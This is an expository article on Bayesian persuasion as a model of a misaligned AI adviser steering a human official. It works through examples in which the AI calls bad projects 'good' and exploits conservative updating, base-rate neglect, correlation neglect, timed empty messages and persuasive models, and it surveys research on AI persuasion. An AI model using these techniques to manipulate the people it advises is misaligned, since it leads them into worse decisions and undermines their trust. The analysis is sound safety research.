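# Limits of applying Bayesian persuasion to humans advised by superhuman AI persuaders

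## The Bayesian persuasion model and its use for AI advisers

Bayesian persuasion is a model in economic theory of how a sender influences a receiver's decision by choosing what information she gets. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model its standard form, generalising earlier work by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo. The sender offers no payment and makes no threat. The receiver reasons perfectly and knows that the sender designed the information and has an interest in her choice, yet she can still do what the sender wants far more often than the facts alone would lead her to. AI safety researchers have taken up the model because it resembles a situation they worry about, in which an AI knows more than the human it advises and has different goals.

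The party that chooses the information is the *sender*, and the party that acts on it is the *receiver*. The receiver's best action depends on a fact she does not know, the *state*. The game runs in this order:

1. Sender and receiver start with the same *prior*, the probabilities they give to the possible states.
2. The sender picks a *signalling scheme*, a rule that fixes how probable each message is in each state. The sender does this before learning the state, and the receiver sees the rule.
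3. Chance settles the state, and the scheme produces a message. The sender cannot swap it for another.
4. The receiver combines prior and message by Bayes' rule, which gives her a *posterior*, her new probabilities for the states.
5. She takes the action with the highest expected payoff under that posterior. If two actions tie, she takes the one the sender prefers.

*Commitment* means that the sender is bound to a rule that the receiver knows. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) describes *cheap talk* as the counterpart of this game without commitment. In cheap talk, the sender can say anything in any state.

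### A worked example

Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate the model with a prosecutor and a judge. The same numbers can describe an official who must approve or reject projects on the advice of an AI. Three projects in ten are good, and both the official and the AI know this. The official scores 1 for a right decision (approving a good project or rejecting a bad one) and 0 for a wrong one, so she approves any project she thinks is at least 50% likely to be good. The AI scores 1 for every approval, whether or not the project is good.

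With no advice the official rejects everything and is right 70% of the time. An AI that always reported the truth would get 30% of projects approved. An AI that called every project good would get none approved, because a message that comes regardless of the state carries no information. The AI does best somewhere in between. Suppose it calls every good project good, and also a share x of the bad ones. When the official hears "good", Bayes' rule gives her

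P(project is good | "good") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

and this stays at or above 0.5 as long as x is at most 3/7. The AI therefore sets x at exactly 3/7. The message "good" now arrives with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, the official's posterior is exactly 0.5, and she approves. The message "bad" arrives the other 40% of the time, only ever for bad projects, and she rejects.

The same calculation is quicker with the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a message in one state divided by its probability in the other. The message "good" is 7/3 times as probable for a good project as for a bad one, and the prior odds of a good project are 3 to 7. Multiplying the two gives even posterior odds.

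| The AI's scheme | Projects approved | Official is right |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, or "good" every time | 0% | 70% |
| Tells the truth every time | 30% | 100% |
| "Good" for all good projects and 3/7 of bad ones | 60% | 70% |
| "Good" for all good projects and half of bad ones | 0% | 70% |

The official knows that 70% of projects are bad and knows the AI's scheme, yet she approves 60% of all projects. She is right as often as if she had rejected every project without hearing the AI. Her errors change from rejecting good projects to approving bad ones, and half of the projects she approves are bad. The last row of the table shows that if the AI calls slightly too many bad projects "good", her posterior after hearing "good" falls to about 0.46 and she approves nothing.

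### Why 60% is the ceiling

Before any message comes, the official can work out what she will believe after each one. Those future beliefs, weighted by how often each will occur, must average out to what she believes now. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this requirement *Bayes plausibility*. With μ₀ for the prior and τ(μ) for the probability that the message leads to posterior μ, it reads

Σ τ(μ) · μ = μ₀

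A rational receiver's posteriors must average to the prior, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the posterior is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a rational receiver imposes no other limit: for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signalling scheme produces it. Every approval needs a posterior of at least 0.5, so the approval rate times 0.5 cannot exceed 0.3, and the approval rate cannot exceed 60%.

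For less simple cases they use a graphical method called *concavification*. The graph's horizontal axis is the official's belief that a project is good, and its vertical axis is the AI's payoff at that belief. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. A scheme that splits the prior of 0.3 into two posteriors gives the AI a weighted average of the payoffs at those posteriors. This average is the height at 0.3 of the straight line joining the two points on the graph. The AI does best with the highest such line, which runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and has a height of 0.6 at 0.3.

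Repeating this for every possible prior gives the smallest concave function that is never below the payoff. Here that function is 2μ up to 0.5 and 1 beyond it. The AI's gain from persuasion is the difference between this function and the original payoff. The gain is 0.6 at a prior of 0.3 and zero at a prior above 0.5, where the official would approve anyway. More generally, a sender does best to disclose nothing if its payoff is concave in the receiver's belief, and everything if its payoff is convex.

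### The receiver's guarantee

The official broke even in the example, and no scheme could have left her worse off in expectation. After each message she picks the best action under the correct posterior, so she expects to do at least as well as with the action she would have taken unadvised. Averaged over all messages, with the weights that Bayes plausibility requires, the unadvised action is worth exactly what it was worth under the prior, so the messages cannot lower her expected payoff. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* by noting that the receiver can always ignore the signal and take the default action.

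If this held for people, it would be a strong safety property, because the proof doesn't depend on what the AI wants or how clever it is. Someone advised by a superhuman persuader would not have to audit its goals or follow its arguments. Knowing its signalling scheme would be enough to ensure that listening did not leave her worse off on average, although the AI could still keep all the value of its information for itself, as it does in the example.

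The guarantee holds only on average and by the receiver's own prior, so a single decision can still go badly. It also covers only losses that count in the receiver's own payoff. If a bad project harms the public more than missing a good one does, and the official's payoff leaves out that difference, the AI makes the public worse off while she breaks even. Kamenica and Gentzkow treat the guarantee as a test of the model, remarking that systematic harm to receivers in the real world would suggest limited rationality.

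### Applications to AI

In May 2022 an economist new to AI alignment asked on a forum for that field whether the model could help people learn from an AI while managing the risk that it manipulates them. The model was attractive because an expert with a convex payoff discloses everything in it, so perhaps one could build an AI with such a payoff.

One commenter doubted that anyone could make a real situation match the game, since a real AI might get the human to do something other than Bayesian updating. They also thought that a payoff that depends on human beliefs would help only in simple, low-stakes domains, unless the designers already knew which beliefs people ought to end up with. Another commenter objected that the possible states must be listed beforehand, which is rarely feasible, and that the model addresses the wrong problem. Designers choose the AI's reward, this commenter argued,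 so they could simply penalise it for withholding the state. The hard part is getting the AI to report the state truthfully, which Bayesian persuasion takes for granted.

The point about truthfulness is the strongest of these. In the worked example, the AI calls bad projects good, but the official knows how often it does so. She therefore takes "good" to mean "even odds" and is not deceived. If she did not know the scheme, the same message would be a lie. The point about rewards is weaker because it assumes that designers can give an AI the objective they intend and that they are on the user's side. The model is of interest mainly where one of those assumptions fails.

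Later work has mostly taken the AI's objective as given. The model suits AI advisers in one respect, because Dughmi and Xu define a signalling scheme as an algorithm that takes a state as input and outputs a message, possibly with some randomness. Their example is a financial adviser who cares about long-term returns and has a client who cares only about short-term ones. There are two stocks, each equally likely to be of low, moderate or high type, with short-term returns of 0, slightly more than 1, and 2 respectively. In the long run, the moderate type returns 1 and the others return 0. Full disclosure and silence both give the adviser an expected long-term return of 1/3. The adviser can raise this to 5/9 by recommending the moderate stock when exactly one of the two is moderate and picking at random otherwise. The client follows this advice willingly and does very slightly better than with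 no advice, though far worse than with full information.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses the framework to measure how well language models persuade, repurposing datasets of humans persuading humans. Pan and colleagues apply it to AI platforms and assistants that have more information than the people they inform. Their running example is an online marketplace that sends fraud warnings to merchants. The platform cares about buyers' trust across the whole market, while each merchant weighs fraud against the cost of checking an order.

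Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much good a misaligned adviser can do its user. The state in their model is a string of n bits, each 0 or 1. The human guesses every bit and scores one point per correct guess. The AI sees the whole string and scores one point for every bit the human guesses to be 1, right or wrong. The official's problem is the case of a single bit, with 1 for a good project. Write R₀ for the human's expected score from the prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that, when the AI uses a scheme that is optimal for itself, the human's expected score is at most

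(n + R₀) / 2

The advice closes at most half the gap between guessing from the prior and getting every bit right. Guessing from the prior gets at least half the bits right, so the human's score with advice is at most 3/2 of the score from guessing alone.

The proof first bounds the sum of the two expected scores. The human gets a point for each correct guess and the AI gets a point for each guess of 1, so both can score on the same bit only if that bit really is 1. The sum is therefore at most n plus the expected number of true 1s, and the higher the AI's expected score, the lower the maximum for the human. Yachbes and Tardos then give a scheme that guarantees the AI a substantial expected score. It draws a second, decoy string from the prior and shows the human both strings without revealing which is real. Wherever at least one string has a 1, the human assigns probability at least one half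 to the true bit being 1, and guesses 1. An optimal scheme gives the AI at least as high an expected score as this one, and the bound follows.

When the bits are independent of one another, the human gains nothing. The AI can then treat each bit separately, and its best rule for a bit with a prior of 0.3 is the one from the worked example, which always recommends 1 when the bit is 1 and does so 3/7 of the time when it is 0. On average, an official who reviews ten unrelated projects approves six and decides correctly on seven, which is the same number she would get right by rejecting them all and three fewer than she would get right with an honest adviser.

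When the bits are correlated, the human can gain from the AI's messages, because a message that moves one belief to exactly one half may move others further than the AI would like. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit prior under which the human's expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The AI gets 5 guesses of 1, compared with the 5.8 that bit-by-bit persuasion would have brought if the bits had been independent, so the human gains the same 0.8 that the AI loses. The largest possible ratio is between 39/31 and 3/2, but its exact value is unknown. These results are bleak for a user with a single misaligned adviser, because the minimum score she is guaranteed can also be the most she gets.

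Competition between advisers can raise that limit. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who consults several AIs, each misaligned in a different way, and assumes that some weighted average of their payoffs is close to her own. Collina, Goel and colleagues prove that if a perfectly aligned AI could teach her the best action, she does nearly as well in every equilibrium of the competition as she would with that AI.

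All these results, the cheerful and the bleak, depend on assumptions that are easy to state for the official and her adviser:

- **Bayesian updating.** On hearing "good" the official moves to exactly 0.5. Pan and colleagues already drop this assumption, on the ground that people may give algorithmic advice too little weight.
- **Shared priors and states.** Both sides put the share of good projects at 0.3, and both divide the world into the same two possibilities.
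- **The sender's knowledge of the receiver.** The AI can settle on 3/7 only because it knows her prior, her threshold for approval and how she reasons.
- **Commitment.** The AI fixes its scheme in advance, the official knows the scheme, and the AI sticks to it even when a bad project turns up that it would like to call good. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) opts for cheap talk as its benchmark because language models that give advice usually cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify.

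## What changes when the human does not update by Bayes' rule

On hearing "good", the official in the worked example updates her belief to exactly 0.5, and the AI chooses its scheme to produce that belief. A real official might stop at 0.45 or overshoot to 0.7. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends the model to such receivers with a *distortion function* D, which maps the correct Bayesian posterior ν to the belief D(ν) that the receiver actually forms. The function can depend on her prior, but it has to be the same for every signalling scheme and every message.

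Concavification still works, because the correct posteriors average to the prior however the receiver updates. For each correct posterior, the AI works out what the receiver will believe instead, what she will do at that belief, and what payoff the AI will get. It then concavifies this payoff as a function of the correct posterior, as it would with a Bayesian receiver.

An updating rule has a distortion function only if the receiver's new belief depends on nothing but how probable her message was in each state relative to the others. *Conservative updating* qualifies. The receiver ends up somewhere between her prior μ₀ and the correct posterior, with a weight χ on the prior:

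D(ν) = χμ₀ + (1 − χ)ν

So does the rule that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980, which has two parameters:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α

Bayes' rule is the case where both exponents, α and β, are 1. The receiver underreacts to the message when β is below 1 and overreacts when it is above 1. When α is below 1, she gives too little weight to the base rate (for the official, three good projects in ten).

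*Correlation neglect* doesn't qualify. A receiver with this bias who sees ten copies of one test result treats them as ten separate tests. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior for one copy as for ten, but her belief differs between the two cases, so no single map from the Bayesian posterior to her belief can produce both. If the number of copies is fixed at K, however, she updates exactly as Grether's rule does with α = 1 and β = K, so she is easy to add to the example.

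### Three biased officials

The first official is conservative and puts 20% of the weight on her prior of 0.3. After a message, her belief that the project is good is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8ν, where ν is the correct posterior. This reaches 0.5 only if ν is at least 0.55. To get any approvals from her, the AI has to make the message "good" more reliable by calling fewer bad projects good.

The second official squares every likelihood ratio, so she needs a ratio of only √(7/3), about 1.53, where a Bayesian needs 7/3. The third gets ten copies of each report and treats them as independent, so a ratio of about 1.09 is enough for her.

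| Official | Bad projects the AI calls "good" | Projects approved | Official is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| Conservative, 20% weight on the prior | 35% | 54.5% | 75.5% |
| Squares every likelihood ratio | 65% | 75.8% | 54.2% |
| Counts ten copies as independent | 92% | 94% | 36% |

When they approve a project, all four officials believe it has even odds of being good. The Bayesian is correct, but the true chance is about 40% for the official who squares and about 32% for the one who counts copies. Both would have done better to ignore the AI and reject everything, so the receiver's guarantee fails for them. With a hundred copies, the official who counts copies would approve more than 99% of projects.

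The conservative official, by contrast, does better than the Bayesian one, and a conservative receiver can never lose on average from a single message. Her belief is a blend of the prior and the correct posterior. Since the prior favours her default action, she switches to another only when the correct posterior favours it over the default.

More conservatism helps her further, up to a weight of 5/7 on the prior. At that weight, only certainty raises her belief to 0.5, so the AI has to tell the truth every time and she is always right. Above 5/7, no single message can persuade her, and she is again right only 70% of the time.

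De Clippel and Zhang's 2020 draft has the same pattern in an example about shopping. A firm decides what to reveal about how well its product suits a buyer who would not buy without further information. The firm does best to reveal only whether the match is above a cutoff, set as low as it can be while still making the sale. A rational buyer therefore buys some products that she would be better off without. If she is biased against the product, the firm has to raise the cutoff, and her actual average payoff rises with the bias until she buys exactly when she should. Beyond that point, more bias makes her miss good purchases, and a strong enough bias rules out any sale. A bias in the product's favour only lowers her payoff. Bervoets, Faure and Renou cite the published paper for the general point that biased receivers can get more information from senders.

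For Grether's rule, a short calculation shows which way the bias cuts. The official approves when the likelihood ratio is at least (7/3)^(α/β), so the AI can call a share (3/7)^(α/β) of the bad projects good, and she is right with probability

1 − 0.7 × (3/7)^(α/β)

Only the ratio of the two exponents matters. If α is smaller than β, she underweights the base rate relative to the message and does worse than with no advice. If α is larger, she does better. An official who underreacts to messages can therefore still do worse than with no advice if she neglects the base rate even more.

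### Whether an AI would prefer a biased human

The 2020 draft proves that a manipulative adviser has no general preference for a human who reasons badly. For any two different updating rules with invertible distortion functions, either of which may be Bayes' rule, the adviser does strictly better with the first rule in some decision problem and strictly better with the second in another.

The proof uses a belief that the two receivers reach from different correct posteriors. Suppose each receiver takes a certain action only at that belief, and the sender gains from the action in one state and loses in the other. The payoffs can be set so that the sender expects to gain from the action at one receiver's correct posterior but not at the other's, and therefore prefers the first receiver. Swapping the payoffs reverses this preference.

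De Clippel and Zhang also give a less contrived case. An employee, Abe, gathers evidence on whether a new venture will succeed, which has a prior probability of 50%. If he is chosen to run it, he gets 1 if it succeeds and −2 if it fails. His manager will choose Abe if she is fairly confident of success, but will choose a bolder colleague if her confidence passes 80%. With a rational manager, Abe has to keep her confidence at 80% by letting the evidence sometimes look favorable when the venture will fail, and his expected payoff is 1/4. A manager who puts 10% weight on her prior is only 80% confident when Bayes' rule gives about 83%. Abe can therefore give her more accurate evidence and still be chosen, which raises his expected payoff to 3/10.

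The theorem should not reassure the official much, though, because it depends on senders who care about the state, and her AI is trying only to get approvals. Some rankings do hold for senders like that. For example, they always prefer a less conservative receiver. The theorem also doesn't cover correlation neglect. A sender can always send a receiver who neglects correlation a single message, which she will interpret as a Bayesian would, so the sender never does worse with her than with a Bayesian and often does much better.

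### Splitting information over time

An AI persuading a Bayesian gains nothing by spreading its information over several messages, because a single message can produce the same distribution of final beliefs as any sequence of messages.

*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) shows that this does not hold for conservative receivers, who never rule anything out. In the running example, the AI never reports "bad" about a good project, so a "bad" report lowers a Bayesian's probability that the project is good to 0, and no later message can change it. The conservative official's probability falls only to 0.06. The AI can then announce a second review that labels every good project "good", along with about 4% of bad ones. A "good" from that review raises her probability to 0.5, and she approves a project that the first report had already shown to be bad. The second round raises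 approvals from 54.5% to 56.4% and lowers her accuracy from 75.5% to 73.6%.

The gain here is small and limited. However many messages the AI sends about bad projects, her average belief that they are good cannot rise above her initial 0.3. Her belief can therefore reach 0.5 for at most 60% of bad projects, which caps approvals at 72% of all projects. Azrieli and Das contrast this with correlation neglect, for which Gilat Levy, Inés Moreno de Barreda and Ronny Razin earlier found that a sender with enough suitably correlated messages can get essentially everything it wants.

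Repetition can also help an honest adviser. An official who puts 80% weight on her prior would reject a project even after conclusive proof that it was good, because the proof would only raise her belief that it is good to 0.44. A second conclusive proof raises it to 0.55, and she approves.

Spreading signals over time helps a persuader exploit some biases but not others. In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2026) proves that, under mild regularity conditions, the timing of signals is irrelevant in all decision problems exactly when the updating rule is *divisible*, meaning that the receiver reaches the same belief whether she processes several signals together or one after another. Squaring is divisible, because squaring two likelihood ratios and then multiplying them gives the same result as multiplying them first and then squaring. The official who squares likelihood ratios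 is very vulnerable to a single message, but spreading that message over time makes her no worse off.

Under base-rate neglect, by contrast, the AI can gain from timing its messages. For problems like the official's, Kobayashi finds that timing helps a persuader under Grether's rule exactly when α is below 1, whatever the value of β. Suppose α = 1/2 and β = 1. Each time this official updates, she moves part of the way towards even odds, even if the message is empty. One empty message takes her from 0.30 to 0.40. If the AI sends its real message straight away, she approves 75.8% of projects. If it sends an empty message first, she approves 86.6% and makes the right decision only 43.4% of the time. An assistant that talks to someone every day has many chances to send empty messages first.

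### How people update

People make errors in both directions when they update their beliefs. Azrieli and Das rely on Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, for the finding that people update too little on new information, and Kobayashi cites the same review for base-rate neglect. Updating too little protects the official but base-rate neglect exposes her, so whether the guarantee holds for a typical person depends on which error is larger in the case at hand.

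Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, tested the persuasion model directly. They asked 400 online workers to guess which of two urns, X or Y, a ball had come from, and paid three cents for each correct guess. The workers knew how likely each urn was and what mix of red and blue balls it held, so they faced the same problem as the official, with the scheme visible to them. One group had a prior of 0.4 for urn X and the other 0.2, but the experiment used mixes that gave both groups the same eight correct posteriors after a red ball, from 0.2 to 0.9.

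At the same correct posterior, workers in the two groups chose differently, and within each group the share choosing X rose with the posterior along a smooth S-shaped curve, with no jump at 0.5. Bayesian workers would have behaved identically in both groups and switched from Y to X at a posterior of 0.5. A model with a distorted posterior and random noise in people's choices predicted new data with less than half the error of a model that combined Bayesian workers with some random guessers.

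Because the curve is smooth, the best scheme for a sender who wanted guesses of X from the group with the 0.4 prior aimed at a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7. An AI that aimed to bring the official to a posterior of 0.65 would call about 23% of bad projects good, compared with 43% under the textbook scheme. Noisy humans can thus get more accurate advice than perfect reasoners, though they lose some of the benefit when they choose wrongly on good evidence. The experiment used tiny stakes and simple urns, and Tang and Ho played the sender, so it is better evidence of how people respond to a known scheme than of how they fare against a skilled persuader.

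### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on skilled persuaders. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human.

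The AI moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Many of the debaters then trained against the AI, and it still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, about 55 words every 92 seconds. Without these limits, it averaged 294 words in under a second.

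The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since their feeling that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

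Among people who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

The study did not test Bayes' rule. Participants had no stated prior and no known signalling scheme, and agreement with a policy has no correct posterior to compare it with. Hackenburg and colleagues leave several explanations open. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Another possibility is that the AI exploits correlation neglect, as in the example of the official with ten copies. This would happen if many of the 37 claims rest on the same few facts and people count each claim separately. Testing it would require a measure of how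 much the claims overlap.

Another possible departure from Bayes' rule is ignoring how the evidence was selected. If an AI can find 37 claims for either side of a question, finding 37 for one side is no evidence about the answer. A Bayesian who knew this would discount the list heavily. Someone who thought they were chatting with an ordinary person might reasonably give it more weight.

### When apparent errors are Bayesian

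Conversely, people who look gullible may be reasoning correctly. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) sets out five ways to persuade a receiver who follows Bayes' rule and understands the sender's strategy. Some messages may be easier to send when the sender has good news. The two sides may share some goals. The receiver may be able to verify the information. The sender may have a reputation to protect, or may commit to a strategy in advance, as in Bayesian persuasion. Someone who changes their mind after hearing checkable facts from an AI may have learned from them.

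Little also shows that Bayes plausibility limits all five, so no sender can systematically shift a Bayesian's belief. An average shift of 12.9 points may not violate this limit, because the debaters had picked the positions they expected to argue most persuasively. If the facts happened to favour those positions, well-informed Bayesians would have moved the same way. A cleaner test would assign an AI to random sides of many factual questions and tell people that it was an advocate. Bayesians with accurate priors would not, on average, move towards the side it was assigned.

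Even if the Bayesian reading is right, it doesn't restore the receiver's guarantee. Citing work by Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser, Kobayashi notes that many biased updating rules produce the same beliefs as Bayes' rule applied to a wrong model of where the evidence comes from. The official who squares every likelihood ratio could be applying Bayes' rule correctly but believe that each report combines two independent inspections. She would still be right only 54.2% of the time, because the guarantee requires her to have both the scheme and the arithmetic right.

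## Different priors and the AI's knowledge of how the human thinks

An official who knows the AI's scheme and updates without error can still lose by listening to the AI if she starts with a wrong estimate of how many projects are good. The standard model rules this out by assuming that she and the AI have the same prior. It also assumes that they have the same list of possible states and that the AI can predict what she will do after every message. If their priors or lists of states differ, the guarantee that she won't lose by listening weakens or loses its meaning. She often gains, however, if the AI can't always predict her actions.

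### Should rational people share a prior?

Economists usually assume that rational people should share a prior. Under this assumption, called the *Harsanyi doctrine* after the game theorist John Harsanyi, people's beliefs differ only because they have received different information. In 1976 Robert Aumann showed that if two people share a prior, and each one's probability for some event is common knowledge between them, then the two probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997) surveys this result.

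Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, used this theorem to argue against the assumption. People disagree in public all the time, so a theory that rules this out fails to explain a good deal. Morris also asked why economists let utilities differ between people but not probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. The argument from public disagreement is not conclusive, because the theorem also requires common knowledge, which people who argue may lack.

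Theorists also have the practical worry that a model without common priors could explain anything. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes this and looks for results that still hold when priors differ.

Hanson (2001) argues in *Why Common Priors* that two Bayesians must have the same prior if they believe that the process that produced their priors was just as likely to have given each of them the other's. This argument gives little reason to expect a human and an AI to share a prior. The official's prior comes from her career and the AI's from its training, and she has no reason to think that either process could as easily have produced the other prior.

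She might still want to adopt the AI's estimate if it has seen more projects than she has. But an AI trying to get projects approved would overstate the share of good ones if she asked, so asking it would not give them a shared prior.

### What a wrong prior costs

Suppose that 30% of projects are good, but the official believes that only 20% are. An AI that designs its scheme for a prior of 0.3 will call 3/7 of bad projects good. When she hears "good", her belief that the project is good rises to only 0.37, which is too low for her to approve it, so she never approves anything. An AI that knows her prior can adjust its scheme.

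| Official's prior | Prior the AI designs for | Bad projects the AI calls "good" | Projects approved | She expects to be right | She is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 43% | 0% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 25% | 47.5% | 80% | 82.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 43% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 67% | 76.7% | 60% | 53.3% |

The optimist in the last row would have been right 70% of the time if she had ignored the AI and rejected everything. Under her own prior, she expects to be right 60% of the time with or without advice. The guarantee actually protects her only if that prior is accurate or too pessimistic. Pessimism about the projects helps a human, as conservative updating does, because it forces the AI to offer better evidence.

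*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) works out the theory for a Bayesian sender and receiver who know that their priors differ. Neither rules out any state, and both understand how the sender's experiment works. Then a fixed formula converts one side's posterior into the other's, whatever the experiment. For example, the optimist's odds that a project is good are always 14/9 times the correct odds. Because the formula is fixed, de Clippel and Zhang can treat a different prior as another distortion function, and concavification still works.

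The sender can exploit disagreement with the receiver about how likely each outcome is, though this disagreement gives the sender no new ways to move the receiver's beliefs. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a project whose benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. His effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, and the bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. The bureaucrat therefore expects a benefit of 1.7 and the politician expects 1.1, so she expects that revealing the true benefit would lower his effort.

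Yet she gains from a test that shows only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. His effort falls to 1.5 if it is and rises to 1.83 if it is not. She thinks the rise is 90% likely, while he thinks it is 60% likely. She therefore expects his effort to average 1.8, while he expects the average to stay at 1.7. If they had shared a prior, no test could have changed the average effort they expected.

Alonso and Câmara prove that, with three or more states, a sender can gain by giving the receiver information for almost every pair of priors. They assume that the receiver's action equals his expectation of the state and that the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action. The result holds even for a sender who wants to minimize the receiver's payoff. Giving an AI a concave payoff makes silence its best option when it shares the human's prior, but a designer could not rely on it to stay silent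 if the priors differed.

A person can also have the right probability for each feature of the world but the wrong joint prior. *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025) studies a receiver who knows how likely each of two features is but ignores the dependence between them. For example, an official might know that 30% of projects are good and that half come from established contractors, but not that nearly all the good ones do. She would then learn nothing about a project's quality from a truthful report about its contractor.

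### Questions without a list of states

Bayes plausibility concerns probabilities over a fixed set of states, so it requires a list of possible answers that both sides could write down beforehand. Whether a project is good has two possible answers, but many questions that people bring to an AI, such as what a city should do about housing, have no such list. Bayes' rule moves probability among possibilities that a person already considers. It doesn't determine what probability she should assign to one she has just heard of.

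Suppose the AI points out that some projects that fail to meet their own goals still win the office a larger grant, and so deserve approval. If the official gives this possibility 30% of the probability she had assigned to bad projects, her belief that approval is right rises from 0.3 to 0.51. She now approves everything, although the AI has given her no evidence about any particular project. The AI may have told her something true and useful, or it may have raised a remote possibility that she overrates, and the standard model cannot distinguish between the two.

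De Clippel and Zhang discuss a partial remedy by Simone Galperti. In Galperti's model, the receiver gives some states a probability of zero. When she sees evidence she thought impossible, she switches to a new prior, which the sender knows in advance, and updates from there. This allows abrupt changes of mind, but the sender must still have the complete list of states.

### Persuasion by interpretation

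A persuader can also change how someone interprets the evidence without changing the evidence itself. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), the persuader offers the receiver a *model* of how probable the known data would be in each state. The receiver adopts whichever available model makes the data most probable, given her prior over the states.

Their main example is an investor looking at an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially considers every success rate equally likely. In the true model, one rate governs all five startups, and the sixth has a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur suggests instead that the success rate changed after the second failure, so that only the last three startups count, which raises the estimate to 80%. The investor adopts this false model because it fits the record better,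 giving it a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% under the true model.

The same rule would let the AI push approvals above the 60% ceiling. Suppose the official is reading a project's file, and the AI proposes a model in which every good project and 3/7 of bad ones would produce exactly this file. Under that model, the file had a probability of 0.6. She prefers the AI's model to her own if the file's probability was lower under hers, as it would be for almost any detailed file. Her belief that the project is good then comes to 0.5, so she approves.

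In the standard example, the AI has to fix these numbers before it sees the project, but here it can choose them after seeing each one. An official willing to consider any model would approve every project and be right 30% of the time.

Real people would find many such models absurd, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam take the set of models that a receiver will consider as given. They also find that the better a model fits the data, the less it can move beliefs, because unsurprising data give little reason to change one's mind. Nobody could persuade a basketball fan that one successful free throw reveals the next LeBron James, because the ordinary explanation fits too well. But more data may not help the receiver, because a longer record gives the entrepreneur more places to claim that things changed.

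Their receivers never invent models of their own, and they don't take into account that the persuader can choose a model after seeing the data. Making receivers warier of biased persuaders doesn't change the main results much. Competition between persuaders tends to favour models that fit the data too well, which leave beliefs close to the prior. The official's belief would then stay near 0.3, and she would reject everything and be right 70% of the time. This protects her from the AI, but she learns little from the data. Collina, Goel and colleagues found a much stronger benefit from competition between AIs that send information.

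*Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) models evidence as bearing on a claim only through a background belief, such as whether the source is reliable. Two Bayesians who differ on the background belief can therefore see the same evidence and still disagree about the claim. If one of them moves towards the other on the background belief, their disagreement about the claim also shrinks. (The paper calls the reduction proportional, which is not generally true, but the direction is right.) A persuader may therefore do better to seek agreement on background beliefs before presenting evidence.

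They tested this idea on 3,051 debates from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change their mind. A language model sorted the tactics in each reply into ten categories. Conceding a point was the strongest predictor of a changed mind, with a regression coefficient of +0.86, followed by showing empathy at +0.39. Replies were less likely to change the poster's mind if they challenged the poster's assumptions (−0.37), deflected (−0.48) or, to a lesser extent, used logic and evidence (−0.16).

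These are correlations, and politeness, length or topic might explain them. People checked the labels on only a sample of 200 replies. The result for evidence also seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuaders who made more factual claims changed people's views more. The forum study recorded only whether a reply used evidence, not how much, so both findings can be true. If concession does work by changing background beliefs, a persuader can alter the prior that the standard model treats as fixed.

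### When the AI is unsure of its human

So far the AI has known the official's prior. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, studies a sender who does not know it and prepares for the worst case. With two states, the worst case is always the lowest possible prior. An AI that knows only that the official's prior lies between 0.2 and 0.4 will therefore design its reports for 0.2. It calls a quarter of bad projects good, 47.5% of projects are approved, and the official decides correctly 82.5% of the time, whichever prior in that range she holds.

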